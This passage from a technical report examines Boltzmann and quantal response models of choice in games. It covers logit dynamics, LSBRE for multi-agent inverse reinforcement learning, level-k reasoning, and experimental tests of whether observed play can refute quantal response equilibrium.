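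Agents are not guaranteed to reach a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), but Leonardos and colleagues prove that they do in weighted zero-sum polymatrix games. A polymatrix game is a network in which each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour but must use the same action in all of them. It is weighted zero-sum if we can multiply each player's total payoff by some positive weight so that the results always add up to zero. If every player has a finite λ, which can differ between players, such a game has exactly one QRE, and play converges to it exponentially fast from any starting point that gives every action positive probability.

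The proof follows the KL divergence from the QRE policies, p\*, to the current ones. With weight wᵢ and rationality parameter λᵢ for player i,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\sum_i w_i\, D(p_i^* \,\|\, p_i) = -\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\lambda_i}\Big[D(p_i^* \,\|\, p_i) + D(p_i \,\|\, p_i^*)\Big]$$

The payoffs cancel out of the right-hand side because, in a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains from a departure from equilibrium the others lose. Only the effect of the noise remains. The right-hand side is negative unless everyone is already at p\*, so the distance always shrinks. If every λ is infinite, the right-hand side is zero and the distance stays constant. In the matching pennies game that Leonardos and colleagues simulate, noiseless learners circle the Nash equilibrium without approaching it.

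Noise also made the outcome more predictable in their larger experiment. Seven players formed a chain, each wanting to match the next player and differ from the previous one, in a game with infinitely many Nash equilibria. In 100 runs without noise, the even-numbered players finished with different probabilities each time. When only the first three players had a finite λ, players 4 and 6 still varied between runs. When all seven were noisy, every run ended at the same QRE. Leonardos and colleagues suggest raising λ slowly, while play tracks the QRE, to approximate a single Nash equilibrium. This resembles McKelvey and Palfrey's path from uniform play, except that learners follow it by adjusting to one another.

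*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* covers the same class of games when players learn from a limited number of rounds. *Smooth Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games with Perturbed Payoffs and Unknown Transitions* (2022) extends smooth fictitious play to Markov games in which the players don't know the transition probabilities. Its convergence results include two-player zero-sum games in which both players have the same entropy term. None of these theorems covers the general case, in which players' interests partly align and partly conflict, as they do in most social situations.

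### Responding to what others are doing now

People can often see what others are currently doing, as when neighbours adopt a technology or drivers choose a lane. *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction* (Blume, 1993) introduced a model for such cases, now called logit dynamics. At each step, one randomly chosen player makes a Boltzmann response to the others' current actions, while the others keep their current actions.

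Because any action can follow any other with positive probability, the process has exactly one long-run distribution over combinations of actions, for any game, finite λ and starting point. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) calls this distribution the "logit equilibrium", a term easily confused with logit QRE. Unlike a QRE, this distribution is always unique, and the players' actions in it can be correlated.

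There is a simple formula for potential games. In these games, a single function Φ of everybody's actions changes by exactly as much as a player's own reward whenever that player alone switches. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2010), in *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics*, give the long-run probability of each combination of actions as

$$P(a_1, \dots, a_n) \propto \exp(\lambda\,\Phi(a_1, \dots, a_n))$$

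This distribution resembles the one that came from maximising entropy for all the players at once, but here the players don't act as a team. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other does, so the potential Φ is the number of defectors. At λ = 1 each player then cooperates independently 27 percent of the time, as in logit QRE, compared with 88 percent under the joint maximum-entropy distribution. Cooperation is lower because the potential includes each player's gain from her own switch but not the benefit that her cooperation brings to the other player.

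Logit dynamics also selects between equilibria. The stag hunt has three QREs at λ = 4. Its potential is 3 if both players hunt hares, 1 if both hunt the stag, and 0 otherwise, so in the long run both hunt hares more than 99.9 percent of the time. Blume proved that for large λ, play in two-player, two-action coordination games concentrates on the risk-dominant equilibrium, where a player loses more by deviating by mistake.

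Reaching the long-run distribution can take a very long time, however. Suppose both hunters start with the stag. To move to hares, one must switch by mistake, and the other must respond before the first switches back. This takes about 112 individual revisions on average at λ = 4 and about 44,000 at λ = 10 (both figures calculated for this report). More rational players will therefore keep hunting the stag for longer, even though in theory they will eventually spend almost all their time on hares. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012) shows that in potential games the time needed to approach the long-run distribution grows at most exponentially with λ. Auletta and colleagues found that it does grow exponentially in coordination games.

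Other games settle quickly at any λ. Auletta and colleagues study a congestion game with three players and two pure equilibria, in which each player's cost is 2 and 5 respectively. In the worse equilibrium, a player who switches alone loses nothing, so even a very careful player switches half the time when selected. The group therefore soon leaves this equilibrium, and the settling time has an upper bound that holds for every λ. Whether the long-run distribution is a useful prediction thus depends on how much players lose by leaving the equilibrium they are in.

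### Logistic stochastic best response equilibrium

Yu and colleagues turned this kind of adjustment into logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE), an equilibrium concept for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Likelihood-based IRL methods require the probability of each combination of actions under any candidate set of rewards. QRE gives these probabilities only as the solution to a set of equations, and Yu and colleagues wanted a procedure that generates them.

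In a one-shot game, the procedure begins with an arbitrary action for each agent. Agent 1 looks at the others' current actions and redraws its own. Agent 2 then does the same, taking agent 1's new action into account, and so on down the list. After the last agent has moved, the procedure returns to agent 1. Each agent draws its new action with probability

$$P_i(a_i \mid a_{-i}) = \frac{\exp(\lambda\, r_i(a_i, a_{-i}))}{\sum_b \exp(\lambda\, r_i(b, a_{-i}))}$$

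where a₋ᵢ stands for the current actions of all the other agents. The LSBRE is the joint distribution of actions at which the process settles. It differs from logit dynamics only in that the agents move in a fixed order. In a QRE, by contrast, the agent first averages its reward over the others' possible actions and then applies the exponential to the average.

For a Markov game with T steps, we work backwards. At the last step there is no future, so the Q-value of each combination of actions is its immediate reward. For every state, we run the one-shot procedure with these Q-values and obtain a joint policy for step T. We then calculate the Q-values one step earlier:

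$$Q_i^t(s, a) = r_i(s, a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\Big[H_i^{t+1}(s') + \sum_{a'} \pi^{t+1}(a' \mid s')\, Q_i^{t+1}(s', a')\Big]$$

Here a and a' are joint actions, π^{t+1} is the joint policy already found for the next step, and H is the entropy of agent i's policy within π^{t+1}. Running the one-shot procedure with the new Q-values gives the joint policy for step t, and we repeat this back to the first step. The LSBRE of the Markov game is the resulting sequence of T joint policies.

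The entropy term plays the same role as in the soft Bellman equation, but that equation divides the entropy by λ and this definition doesn't. The two therefore give entropy the same weight only at λ = 1, the value Yu and colleagues use in the rest of their paper. They also prove a link with maximum causal entropy. With the other agents' behaviour fixed, an agent's LSBRE responses bring the probabilities of whole sequences of play as close as possible, in KL divergence, to probabilities proportional to the exponential of that agent's total reward.

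The agents adjust to one another within each step of the game, before any action takes effect. This makes sense if they can see one another hesitate and correct themselves, or if they share some signal. It is harder to justify if they must act simultaneously without communicating.

### Matching an action and matching a probability

The two-driver game, in which each driver gets 1 if both choose the same side and 0 otherwise, shows how much this matters. The figures below are calculated from the definitions, not taken from Yu and colleagues' paper.

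Under LSBRE, the player whose turn it is sees the other's action. Matching it earns 1 and not matching earns 0, so at λ = 1 she matches with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73. This is true at every turn, whoever moves, so the players match 73 percent of the time. (The joint maximum-entropy distribution gave 88 percent because it counted their shared reward twice, once for each player.)

In a QRE, each player responds to the other's probability of going left. Uniform play is a solution at every λ, and under it the players match only 50 percent of the time.

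It is the only QRE until the path of solutions splits at λ = 2. To see why, let p and q be the players' probabilities of going left, and write m = 2p − 1 and n = 2q − 1 for how far each leans to the left. Going left is worth n more than going right to the first player, and m more to the second. The Boltzmann formula then becomes

$$m = \tanh(\lambda n/2), \qquad n = \tanh(\lambda m/2)$$

The hyperbolic tangent of any nonzero number is closer to zero than the number itself. If λ is at most 2 and either player leans, each must lean less than the other, which is impossible, so neither leans. Above λ = 2, the curve tanh(λm/2) is steeper than the diagonal at m = 0 but stays between −1 and 1, so it crosses the diagonal again on each side of zero. These two crossings are the branches that lead to both players keeping left or both keeping right.

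| λ | Match, LSBRE | Match, QRE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 or 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.50 or 0.96 |

LSBRE players can coordinate at any positive λ because each always has the other's actual choice to follow. Coordination depends on taking turns as well as seeing actions. If both players revise at once, each responding to the other's previous action, they often both switch and fail to match again. A short calculation shows that they then match exactly half the time in the long run, at any λ. *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* (2012) derives the long-run distribution for simultaneous revision in a class of potential games, and this distribution differs from the one for turn-taking.

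Blume and Durlauf, in *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models*, draw the same contrast for a group in which everybody wants to do what the others do. When people respond to the group's expected behaviour, there is one solution if λ times the strength of the desire to conform is below a threshold, and three if it is above. An even split is always a solution. When people respond to observed actions, the process spends most of its time near full agreement if λ is high, and an even split is the least likely outcome. They also report that the two kinds of equilibrium become more similar as each person interacts with more of the others. This makes sense because the average of many observed actions is close to the average people would expect.

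### When interests conflict

Changing one player's payoffs turns the game into matching pennies. The matcher still earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, but the opponent now earns 1 for a mismatch and 0 otherwise. With alternating moves and λ = 1 (again calculated for this report), the probability of a match is 0.73 just after the matcher moves, because she has just responded to the opponent's action, and 0.27 just after the opponent moves. Play never settles at a single joint distribution, and whoever moved last has the advantage. At λ = 3 the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, so the order of moves matters more when the players are more rational.

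Yu and colleagues specify that agents move in a fixed order, but not when in the cycle to read off the result. If we read it at the end of each round of moves, the last agent on the list wins 73 percent of the time, even though both players choose at once in the game being modelled. We could instead pick the next agent to move at random, as Blume does. Auletta and colleagues show that all four outcomes of matching pennies are then equally likely at every λ, so a match has probability 0.50, as in the QRE.

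In potential games, the order in which players move doesn't affect the long-run distribution. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) notes that this distribution doesn't depend on the probabilities with which each player gets to move. A fixed order also gives the same distribution, because a Boltzmann response by any player leaves it unchanged. Order matters in matching pennies, which isn't a potential game, because the two players' response rules conflict. The matcher's rule produces a match 73 percent of the time whatever the opponent does, so any joint distribution that agrees with it must have matches 73 percent of the time. The opponent's rule requires 27 percent, so no joint distribution can agree with both. Statisticians call such a pair of conditional distributions incompatible.

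Yu and colleagues recognise this possibility. If the conditionals are compatible, as they are when all the agents share one reward, their procedure is a Gibbs sampler, a standard method for drawing from a joint distribution one variable at a time. If the conditionals are incompatible, it is a pseudo-Gibbs sampler, which Yu and colleagues say works well in practice. They cite research on dependency networks, which are models that assemble a joint distribution from separately estimated conditionals. When those conditionals are learned from enough data, the conditionals of the resulting joint distribution nearly match them.

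This reply seems to address a different problem. Conditionals estimated from data on a single joint distribution disagree because of estimation error, which shrinks as the data grow. In matching pennies, they disagree because the players want opposite things, so more data won't reconcile them. If we sample outcomes just after the matcher moves, the opponent appears to favour matches. An observer who fitted the opponent's Boltzmann response to these outcomes would conclude that the opponent earns 1 more from a match, when she actually earns 1 less. If the mover is chosen at random, neither player appears to care about the outcome. The learning algorithm that Yu and colleagues build on LSBRE fits these conditional responses, so its theoretical justification is much stronger for agents with common goals than for rivals. Blume and Durlauf find that a joint distribution consistent with everyone's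 conditional responses typically doesn't exist unless the agents are very similar.

LSBRE can describe simultaneous choice poorly even where the order of moves is irrelevant. In two-player games, the order affects how the players' actions are correlated but not how often each player takes each action, so we can compare LSBRE with Ochs's experiment, in which Row earned 4 for Up-Left. If Row and Column responded to each other's current actions, Column would play Left at least 41 percent of the time, whatever each player's value of λ (also calculated for this report). In the experiment, Column played Left between 28.5 and 39.3 percent of the time in the four blocks of periods. QRE allows frequencies as low as 20 percent. The difference arises because the size of the prize matters much more to a Row player who has to guess Column's action than to one who can see it. After seeing Left, Row will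 choose Up almost regardless of whether the prize is 4 or 40, and after seeing Right, Row cannot win the prize.

Later work doesn't always distinguish the two concepts. In *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025) credit Yu and colleagues with a condition in which each agent makes a Boltzmann response to its Q-value averaged over the other agents' policies, which is the form of a QRE. This condition gives a match probability of 0.50 in matching pennies without specifying who moved last. But at λ = 1 it also gives 0.50 when both players want to match, so it would not capture the coordination that people achieve by watching each other.

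## The view that human errors are systematic

Random noise makes a person err in different directions on different days, but many human errors go the same way every time. Bergerson calls these errors biases and argues that a model of noise alone can't describe human behaviour. A Boltzmann policy can accommodate a bias only by lowering λ, which treats it as noise, or by changing the rewards, which treats it as a preference. In Bergerson's example, a footballer undervalues distant options. She shoots when she should pass to a team-mate who is far away, and an observer who allows only for noise will eventually conclude that she likes shooting.

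In some cases neither way works. The economist Maurice Allais asked people to make two choices. In the first, option A is a certain $1 million, and option B gives an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. In the second, A is an 11 percent chance of $1 million and B is a 10 percent chance of $5 million. Most people take A in the first choice and B in the second. If u is the reward from each sum in millions, A's advantage in expected reward is

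$$0.11\,u(1) - 0.10\,u(5) - 0.01\,u(0)$$

in both choices. A Boltzmann policy therefore gives A the same probability both times, whatever λ and u are, and can't have most people switching from A to B.

### Reasoning a limited number of steps

In games, the best-known models of systematic error limit how far players think ahead. The level-k model, which economists developed in the 1990s, assigns each player a level. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player takes the best action against level 0, a level-2 player against level 1, and so on.

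The following game comes from an experiment with students in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* (Friedman and Ward, 2019). Each point is a 1 percent chance of winning $10.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Row 6, Column 0 | Row 0, Column 20 |
| Down | Row 8, Column 20 | Row 20, Column 4 |

Against a level-0 opponent, Row expects 3 from Up and 14 from Down, so a level-1 Row plays Down. Column expects 10 from Left and 12 from Right, so a level-1 Column plays Right. A level-2 Column expects Row to play Down, which makes Left worth 20 and Right 4, so she plays Left. Row plays Down at every level above 0, because Down is better whatever Column does.

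The cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed in 2004, changes what players believe about one another. A level-2 player responds to a mixture of levels 0 and 1 in their actual proportions. If levels follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5, as the 2004 paper recommends, a level-2 Column thinks that 40 percent of the lower-level players are level 0. She then expects Down 80 percent of the time and still plays Left.

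The students' choices fit limited reasoning much better than they fit logit QRE. Before anyone had stated beliefs, 4 percent of Rows played Up and 22 percent of Columns played Right. Given how the others actually played, a Row lost about 6 points by playing Up and a Column lost about 14.6 by playing Right, so the mistake that lost more points was over five times as common. No logit QRE with a single λ comes close to both figures. A λ low enough for Columns to play Right 22 percent of the time implies that Rows should play Up 25 percent of the time, while matching the Rows requires a λ so high that Columns should almost never play Right.

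Giving Columns a lower λ than Rows would fit this game, but the students also played it with the roles exchanged. In that version, 2 percent of Columns made the simple mistake and 22 percent of Rows made the one that lost them more. A λ low enough to explain the Columns' errors in the first version implies that more than a third of Columns would make the simple mistake in the second. The errors depended on how many steps of reasoning a position required, which a player's λ can't represent.

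However, limited depth may not account for the whole 22 percent. Later in the experiment, the students estimated, on average, about an 85 percent chance that an opponent would take the obviously better action. Someone who believes this should play Left.

Other evidence for levels comes from the 11–20 game. Two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus of 20. A level-1 player asks for 19 and a level-2 player for 18. *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game* (Goeree, Louis and Zhang, 2016) replicated earlier experiments in which people's choices corresponded to levels 0 to 3.

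### Boltzmann responses to mistaken beliefs

Limited reasoning is compatible with Boltzmann choice. Stahl and Wilson combined the two in 1994 in a model now called quantal level-k, in which players respond noisily to beliefs that may be wrong. With levels 0 to 2, the model is

$$\pi_1(a) \propto \exp(\lambda_1\, r(a \mid \text{random play})), \qquad \pi_2(a) \propto \exp(\lambda_2\, r(a \mid \hat\pi_1))$$

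where r(a | ·) is the expected reward of action a against the stated behaviour, and π̂₁ is what a level-2 player expects from level 1. She knows that level-1 players are noisy but may be wrong about their λ. The model has five parameters, which are λ₁, λ₂, the λ used in π̂₁, and the population shares of two of the three levels. Unlike QRE, it has no simultaneous equations to solve, since each level depends only on the one below, so it always gives exactly one prediction.

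In the students' game, suppose that a third of the players are level 1, the rest are level 2, and everyone has λ = 0.3 and knows it. Level-1 Columns play Right 65 percent of the time, because they think it is slightly better, while level-2 Columns do so only 1 percent of the time. Overall, 22 percent of Columns play Right and 2 percent of Rows play Up. The same λ and share of level-1 players also fit the version with the roles exchanged.

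Noisy introspection, a model by Goeree and Holt, replaces fixed levels of reasoning with noise that grows at each step of reasoning. The model assigns λ to a player's own choice, λ/t to what she thinks the other player will do, λ/t² to what she thinks the other player expects of her, and so on, with t > 1. After enough steps, the choices become nearly uniform, so the starting point no longer matters.

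### Ten experimental datasets

These examples come from a few games, and a flexible model can fit a few games by luck. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) therefore compared how well the models predict games they were not fitted to. They pooled ten published datasets, with 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games. They fitted each model to nine tenths of the games, scored it on the rest, and repeated this with many splits.

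The score is how many times more probable the held-out choices are under the model than under random play. In 82 percent of the games, people took actions that have probability zero in every Nash equilibrium, so Wright and Leyton-Brown tested a version of Nash equilibrium in which players sometimes choose at random. In the best fit, well over half of all choices were random.

On the pooled data, both level-k and cognitive hierarchy predicted better than QRE and noisy introspection, but the individual datasets were divided. Quantal level-k generally beat all four. Wright and Leyton-Brown then tried variations on it, including a quantal cognitive hierarchy in which everyone has the same λ and knows it:

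| Model | Parameters | Improvement over random play |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy, Poisson levels, no noise above level 0 | 1 | about 10^90 |
| Quantal level-k, levels 0 and 1 only | 2 | 10^87.4 |
| Quantal level-k, levels 0 to 2 (the original) | 5 | 10^108.7 |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, Poisson levels | 2 | 10^110.5 |
| Quantal level-k, levels 0 to 3, one true λ | 7 | 10^113.5 |

Adding Boltzmann responses to the cognitive hierarchy model improved its score by a factor of about 10^20. Adding a second step of reasoning to a noisy one-step model improved its score by about as much, so each idea seems to capture something the other misses. Simply allowing for errors doesn't seem to be enough. The version of level-k in the comparison already had errors, which were equally likely however much payoff they lost, and it did about as well as the cognitive hierarchy model on most datasets.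 This is good evidence that mistakes are rarer when they lose more payoff, even though QRE lost the comparison.

The fitted parameters of quantal level-k are harder to believe. On the pooled data, 32 percent of players are level 0, whereas many researchers assume that hardly anyone is. Level-1 players have a λ of 0.16 for each cent of payoff, but level-2 players believe it is 0.05. Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest that the lower figure may stand in for level-2 players' awareness that some opponents are level 0, which the cognitive hierarchy version represents directly. They also take seriously the possibility that many people don't think strategically. Their estimate of the mean level in the plain cognitive hierarchy model is well below 1, about half the recommended 1.5, or less, but in that model level 0 has to account for all the noise.

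The comparison covers only games that people weren't playing repeatedly. QRE's assumption of correct beliefs is least plausible in these games, because players have had little chance to learn what others do. QRE could do better among experienced players.

### Asking players what they expect

An observer can't tell from choices alone whether a player misjudged the payoffs or the opponent. Friedman (2022), in *Stochastic Equilibria*, developed noisy belief equilibrium, in which players always take the best action given their beliefs, but those beliefs vary randomly around the truth. In matching pennies games such as Ochs's, this theory allows exactly the same combinations of choice frequencies as a version of QRE that assumes only that players choose better actions more often and that they choose an action more often when its payoff rises.

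Friedman and Ward separated the two sources of error by asking players directly for their beliefs. Their main games were six versions of matching pennies that differed only in Row's prize for Up-Left. The version with a prize of 80 is Ochs's game with all payoffs multiplied by 20. The 164 students kept the role of Row or Column throughout and received no feedback. They first played 20 rounds, and then 110 of them played 40 more. In each round of this second stage, before choosing an action, they stated the probability that a randomly chosen opponent from the first stage had taken a given action. Each main game came up five times in the second stage, and students had a better chance of winning $5 if they reported their beliefs honestly.

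Individual students' beliefs were noisy. A student's five answers about the same game spanned 23 percentage points on average. In the 2024 version of the paper, Friedman and Ward estimate that noise in beliefs matters as much as noise in choices for explaining play.

Students responded to their beliefs roughly as a Boltzmann policy predicts. Row players took the better action given their stated beliefs 64 percent of the time, and Column players, whose payoffs were simpler, did so 85 percent of the time. Among Column players, a belief one percentage point higher changed the probability of an action by about half a percentage point, even when the belief was at least 30 points from the threshold at which the best action changes. A player who always took the best action would not have reacted to such differences.

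Beliefs were also biased, and the bias depended on the player's role. Rows' average beliefs about Columns were nearly right, though slightly too close to even odds. Columns overwhelmingly expected Rows to play Up when the prize was large and Down when it was small, but Rows stayed much closer to an even split.

This is a serious problem for QRE, as two of the games show:

| Prize for Up-Left | Row played Up | Column played Left |
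|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 27% |
| 10 | 51% | 66% |

Column's own payoffs are identical in the two games, and Row played Up equally often, so Left and Right were about equally good for Column in both. Under QRE, she should have behaved almost identically in the two games, unless she reacted extremely sharply to differences in Row's play too small for the experiment to detect. Her stated beliefs explain her choices in both games. Someone who assumed she had correct beliefs about Row's play would instead have to conclude that she likes Right in the first game and Left in the second.

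The even split among Rows also concealed a pattern. Levels 1 and 2 play Up when the prize is large, while levels 3 and 4 play Down because they expect Column to avoid Left. Friedman and Ward measured sophistication separately by asking students how likely an opponent was to take the second step of reasoning in the game discussed earlier. Rows' average estimate was 56 percent and Columns' was 33 percent, but the true figure was about 78 percent. When the prize was large, less sophisticated Rows tended to play Up and more sophisticated ones tended to play Down, so as a group they appeared to choose almost at random.

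Sophisticated Row players could also explain behaviour that no QRE allows. With a prize of 40, Row played Up only 42 percent of the time, although in every QRE of that game Row plays Up more than 50 percent of the time. Play in the last block of Ochs's experiment was also inconsistent with any QRE.

Students were assigned their roles at random, so Friedman and Ward conclude that playing as Row made students think more deeply. In the latest version of their paper, from 2025, they attribute both the beliefs and the noise in them to how much an action's payoff stands out. Asking about beliefs also seems to have changed how Rows played. With a prize of 80, they played Up 38 percent of the time in the second stage, down from 50 percent in the first. A separate group of 54 students who were never asked about beliefs showed no such change. The experiment may therefore overstate how carefully people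 in Row's position normally think.

### Keeping only the order of the probabilities

If people's beliefs are wrong and the exponential form is doubtful, we could assume only that people choose better actions more often. Goeree and Louis did this in 2018 with M equilibrium. It requires a player's choice probabilities to rank her actions in the same order as the payoffs she expects, and her beliefs to rank them in the same order as the true payoffs do. The beliefs can otherwise be wrong, and there is no λ to estimate.

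In Ochs's game, the M equilibrium contains every combination in which Up is above 50 percent and Left is between 20 and 50 percent. Column may believe that Row plays Up 95 percent of the time when Row actually plays it 60 percent of the time, because Right is the better action in both cases. This allows for the kind of bias that Friedman and Ward found in Column players. But the M equilibrium rules out Row playing Up less than half the time when the prize is large, so it can't explain the last block of Ochs's data or the game with a prize of 40.

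The set covers 15 percent of all possible combinations of choice probabilities in this game, and such sets shrink quickly as the numbers of players and actions grow. But M equilibrium does not assign probabilities to the combinations within the set. A player who takes the better action 51 percent of the time is as consistent with the theory as one who takes it 99 percent of the time. An observer who wants to infer rewards from choices needs a likelihood, and would have to add assumptions to get one.

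### Putting the biases inside the formula

Defenders of the Boltzmann policy can reply that it describes how people respond to the rewards they expect, and that those expectations need not be accurate. If people weigh losses too heavily or misjudge their opponents, we can put the distorted utilities or beliefs into the formula and keep the exponential. Quantal level-k does this for beliefs, and it predicted better than QRE.

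Friedman and Ward make similar changes to the model. In the 2019 version of their paper, Rows broke the rule that players choose the better action more often. In every game, they chose the worse action more than half the time over some range of beliefs. Most of these violations disappear if each additional point is worth less to a player than the one before. For 37 of the 54 Rows, a statistical test rejected the assumption that all points are worth the same, and 31 of those 37 valued additional points less. In the 2024 version, Friedman and Ward find support for the rule and for the other assumptions behind QRE, except the assumption that beliefs are unbiased.

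To explain the beliefs, the 2019 version assumes that a player thinks a share α of her opponents are level 3 and the rest level 1, all of them noisy. It has four parameters for each person, namely the curvature of her utility, her own λ, α, and the λ she attributes to others, while QRE has one parameter for everybody. Each student gave only 30 pairs of choices and stated beliefs in these games, so some of the four are probably hard to estimate.

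Modeling systematic errors doesn't always require many extra parameters. Wright and Leyton-Brown's quantal cognitive hierarchy has only one more parameter than QRE, the mean level, and it predicted better than the five-parameter original. But adding freedom without adding a specific bias can make a theory much harder to refute from choices alone. When Friedman and Ward allow noise in both choices and beliefs, while still requiring the beliefs to be unbiased, the share of possible outcomes that the theory allows in the game with a prize of 80 rises from 15 to 51 percent.

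Some biases can also be captured only by changing a particular part of the model. Changing the utilities can't resolve Allais's paradox, since the calculation holds for any u. The modeller would have to change how the model weights probabilities, for example by giving extra weight to certainty. The formula would then no longer use expected reward, which is part of the definition of a Boltzmann policy.

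There is also evidence against the noisy response itself. Wolff (2023) found that about 25 percent of players expected their opponents' choices to cluster symmetrically around the middle of the options. Quantal response doesn't readily explain how these players turned their beliefs into actions, so correcting the beliefs in the formula would not be enough. The pattern also appears in the 11–20 game, and classifying people by their beliefs in one game helped predict their behaviour in the other. Wolff (2025) concludes that even simple games require a mix of player types. If so, a single corrected formula would fail to describe a substantial minority of players.

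### Drivers merging into traffic

Researchers have also tried to infer reasoning depth and rewards together. When a lane ends and two cars must merge, a driver who slows down may care a lot about safety, or she may expect the other driver to push in. Observers who assume her depth of reasoning, rather than infer it, could mistake her expectation for a preference.

Bergerson describes a method by Tian and co-authors that uses drivers' behaviour to learn each driver's depth of reasoning and a coefficient that plays the role of λ. Drivers at the lowest level of reasoning are short-sighted. The method does not assume equilibrium, because each driver responds to her own model of the other. The observer also does not need to specify in advance which driver leads and which follows. Tian and co-authors tested the method on simulated agents and on recordings of real drivers in forced merges.

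In the students' game, with λ = 0.3 and known payoffs, a level-1 Column plays Right about 54 times as often as a level-2 Column, so a single choice of Right is strong evidence for level 1. If the payoffs are unknown, the choice could be explained just as well by a level-2 Column who likes Right. To infer her depth, an observer would need to see her in other games, where depth and preference lead to different actions.

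The method assumes that a driver's depth stays constant, but Tian and co-authors' analysis of the recordings suggests that it fluctuates early in a merge, while the drivers compete for dominance. Letting depth vary would be more realistic, but the observer could then explain almost any change of behaviour as a change of depth, which would make the rewards harder to identify. The published tests also involve only two drivers at a time, although the method can in principle handle more.

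## Can observed play count against the formula?

An observer who can assign a driver a new depth of reasoning at every moment can explain almost any behaviour. Haile and colleagues show that quantal response equilibrium (QRE) has a similar weakness in its general form. If the researcher can choose how the players' errors are distributed, some QRE will exactly match any behaviour in a single game, as long as every action has positive probability. A good fit to one game is therefore no evidence for QRE, however many times people played the game. The Boltzmann formula with a single λ is much easier to contradict, and several experiments have done so.

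### Errors that fit anything

Goeree and colleagues show that a theory in which people try to maximise their payoff can fit choices that seem to be strong evidence against it. Suppose a person chooses between actions worth 1 and 2, and takes the worse one 90 percent of the time. The theory can explain this if she always sees the value of the better action correctly, but her error on the worse action is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. Her errors average zero, so she isn't biased, yet nine times out of ten the worse action looks worth 3 and she takes it.

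In this example the errors on the two actions have different distributions. The same result can occur with identical distributions if the errors are correlated. Suppose the error on the better action is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10, and the error on the worse action is always 2 higher, except that values above 10 wrap around to the bottom of the range. Both errors then have the same uniform distribution, but the worse action still looks better 90 percent of the time.

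Errors that fit observed play are no harder to construct for games than for individual decisions. Once we know how the opponents played, every action has a fixed expected payoff, so we can construct each player's errors separately. In the last block of Ochs's matching pennies experiment, for example, both players chose their better action less than half the time, which no logit QRE allows. Row played Down 54.5 percent of the time, although it was worth 0.425 less than Up. If the error on Down is +1 with probability 0.545 and about −1.2 otherwise, Row plays Down exactly that often. An error on Right of +1 with probability 0.715, and about −2.5 otherwise, reproduces Column's frequencies in the same way. With these errors, the observed frequencies are a QRE.

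The theorem also limits what we can infer about payoffs from behaviour. Haile and colleagues point out that if known payoffs don't rule out any behaviour, then the behaviour in a single game can't rule out any payoffs.

### Ruling out strange errors

Haile and colleagues conclude that any test of QRE must add assumptions about the errors, and they don't regard their theorem as a criticism of QRE itself. In reply, Goeree and colleagues proposed regular QRE, which restricts the choice probabilities directly. Every action must have positive probability, and the probabilities must vary smoothly with payoffs. If an action's payoff rises while the others stay the same, it must become more likely (responsiveness). An action with a higher expected payoff must also be more likely than one with a lower expected payoff (monotonicity). This last condition excludes the person who takes the worse action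 90 percent of the time.

These conditions rule out a lot. Goeree and colleagues consider a matching pennies game in which Row gets 9 for Up-Left and 1 for Down-Right, and loses 1 otherwise. Up is better for Row whenever Column plays Left more than a sixth of the time. Left is better for Column whenever Row plays Up less than half the time. In a regular QRE, Row must therefore play Up at least half the time, and Column must play Left between a sixth and half of the time. This region covers a sixth of all possible combinations of the two frequencies, and play outside it would count against the theory.

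Some observed play falls outside the corresponding region. In Friedman and Ward's game with a prize of 40, Row played Up 42 percent of the time, but in every regular QRE Row plays Up more than half the time. The last block of Ochs's data also falls outside its region, though that block is short.

A defender could still give up monotonicity, because it fails for some errors that are plausible when one action is much harder to evaluate than the others. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the player evaluates them with independent normal errors whose variances are 10, 0.01 and 0.01. The player takes the action worth 1 about 26 percent of the time and the action worth 2 almost never. (The example is from Goeree and colleagues, who put the first figure at about half, which would need a larger variance.) In 2005, however, Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people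 behave this way.

Haile and colleagues prefer to compare behaviour across games, assuming that the errors keep the same distribution. One of their tests removes an action from the first mover in a game with two successive moves. The second mover's replies to the remaining actions should stay the same, and so should the first mover's expected payoffs from those actions. If choices come from random errors added to payoffs, none of the remaining actions can become less likely. Under rational inattention, one of them can, because the removed action may have been the player's reason for gathering information. The test could therefore help distinguish two of the justifications for the Boltzmann formula, and it does not require errors to be independent or follow a Gumbel distribution.

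### What a single λ rules out

In Ochs's game, Row playing Up 90 percent of the time and Column playing Left 40 percent of the time is a regular QRE. It is also a logit QRE if Row has a λ of 2.2 and Column a λ of 0.51, but no single λ produces both frequencies. As a common λ rises from zero, the solution traces a curve through the square of possible frequencies, and a curve has no area. Almost any pair of frequencies would therefore contradict the common-λ model if we could measure them exactly.

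In a 2000 study of asymmetric games, cited by Haile and colleagues, McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found that a single λ didn't fit both players and proposed separate values. Separate values restore much of the flexibility that a single λ removes. In Ochs's game, they allow every combination with Up above 50 percent and Left between 20 and 50 percent.

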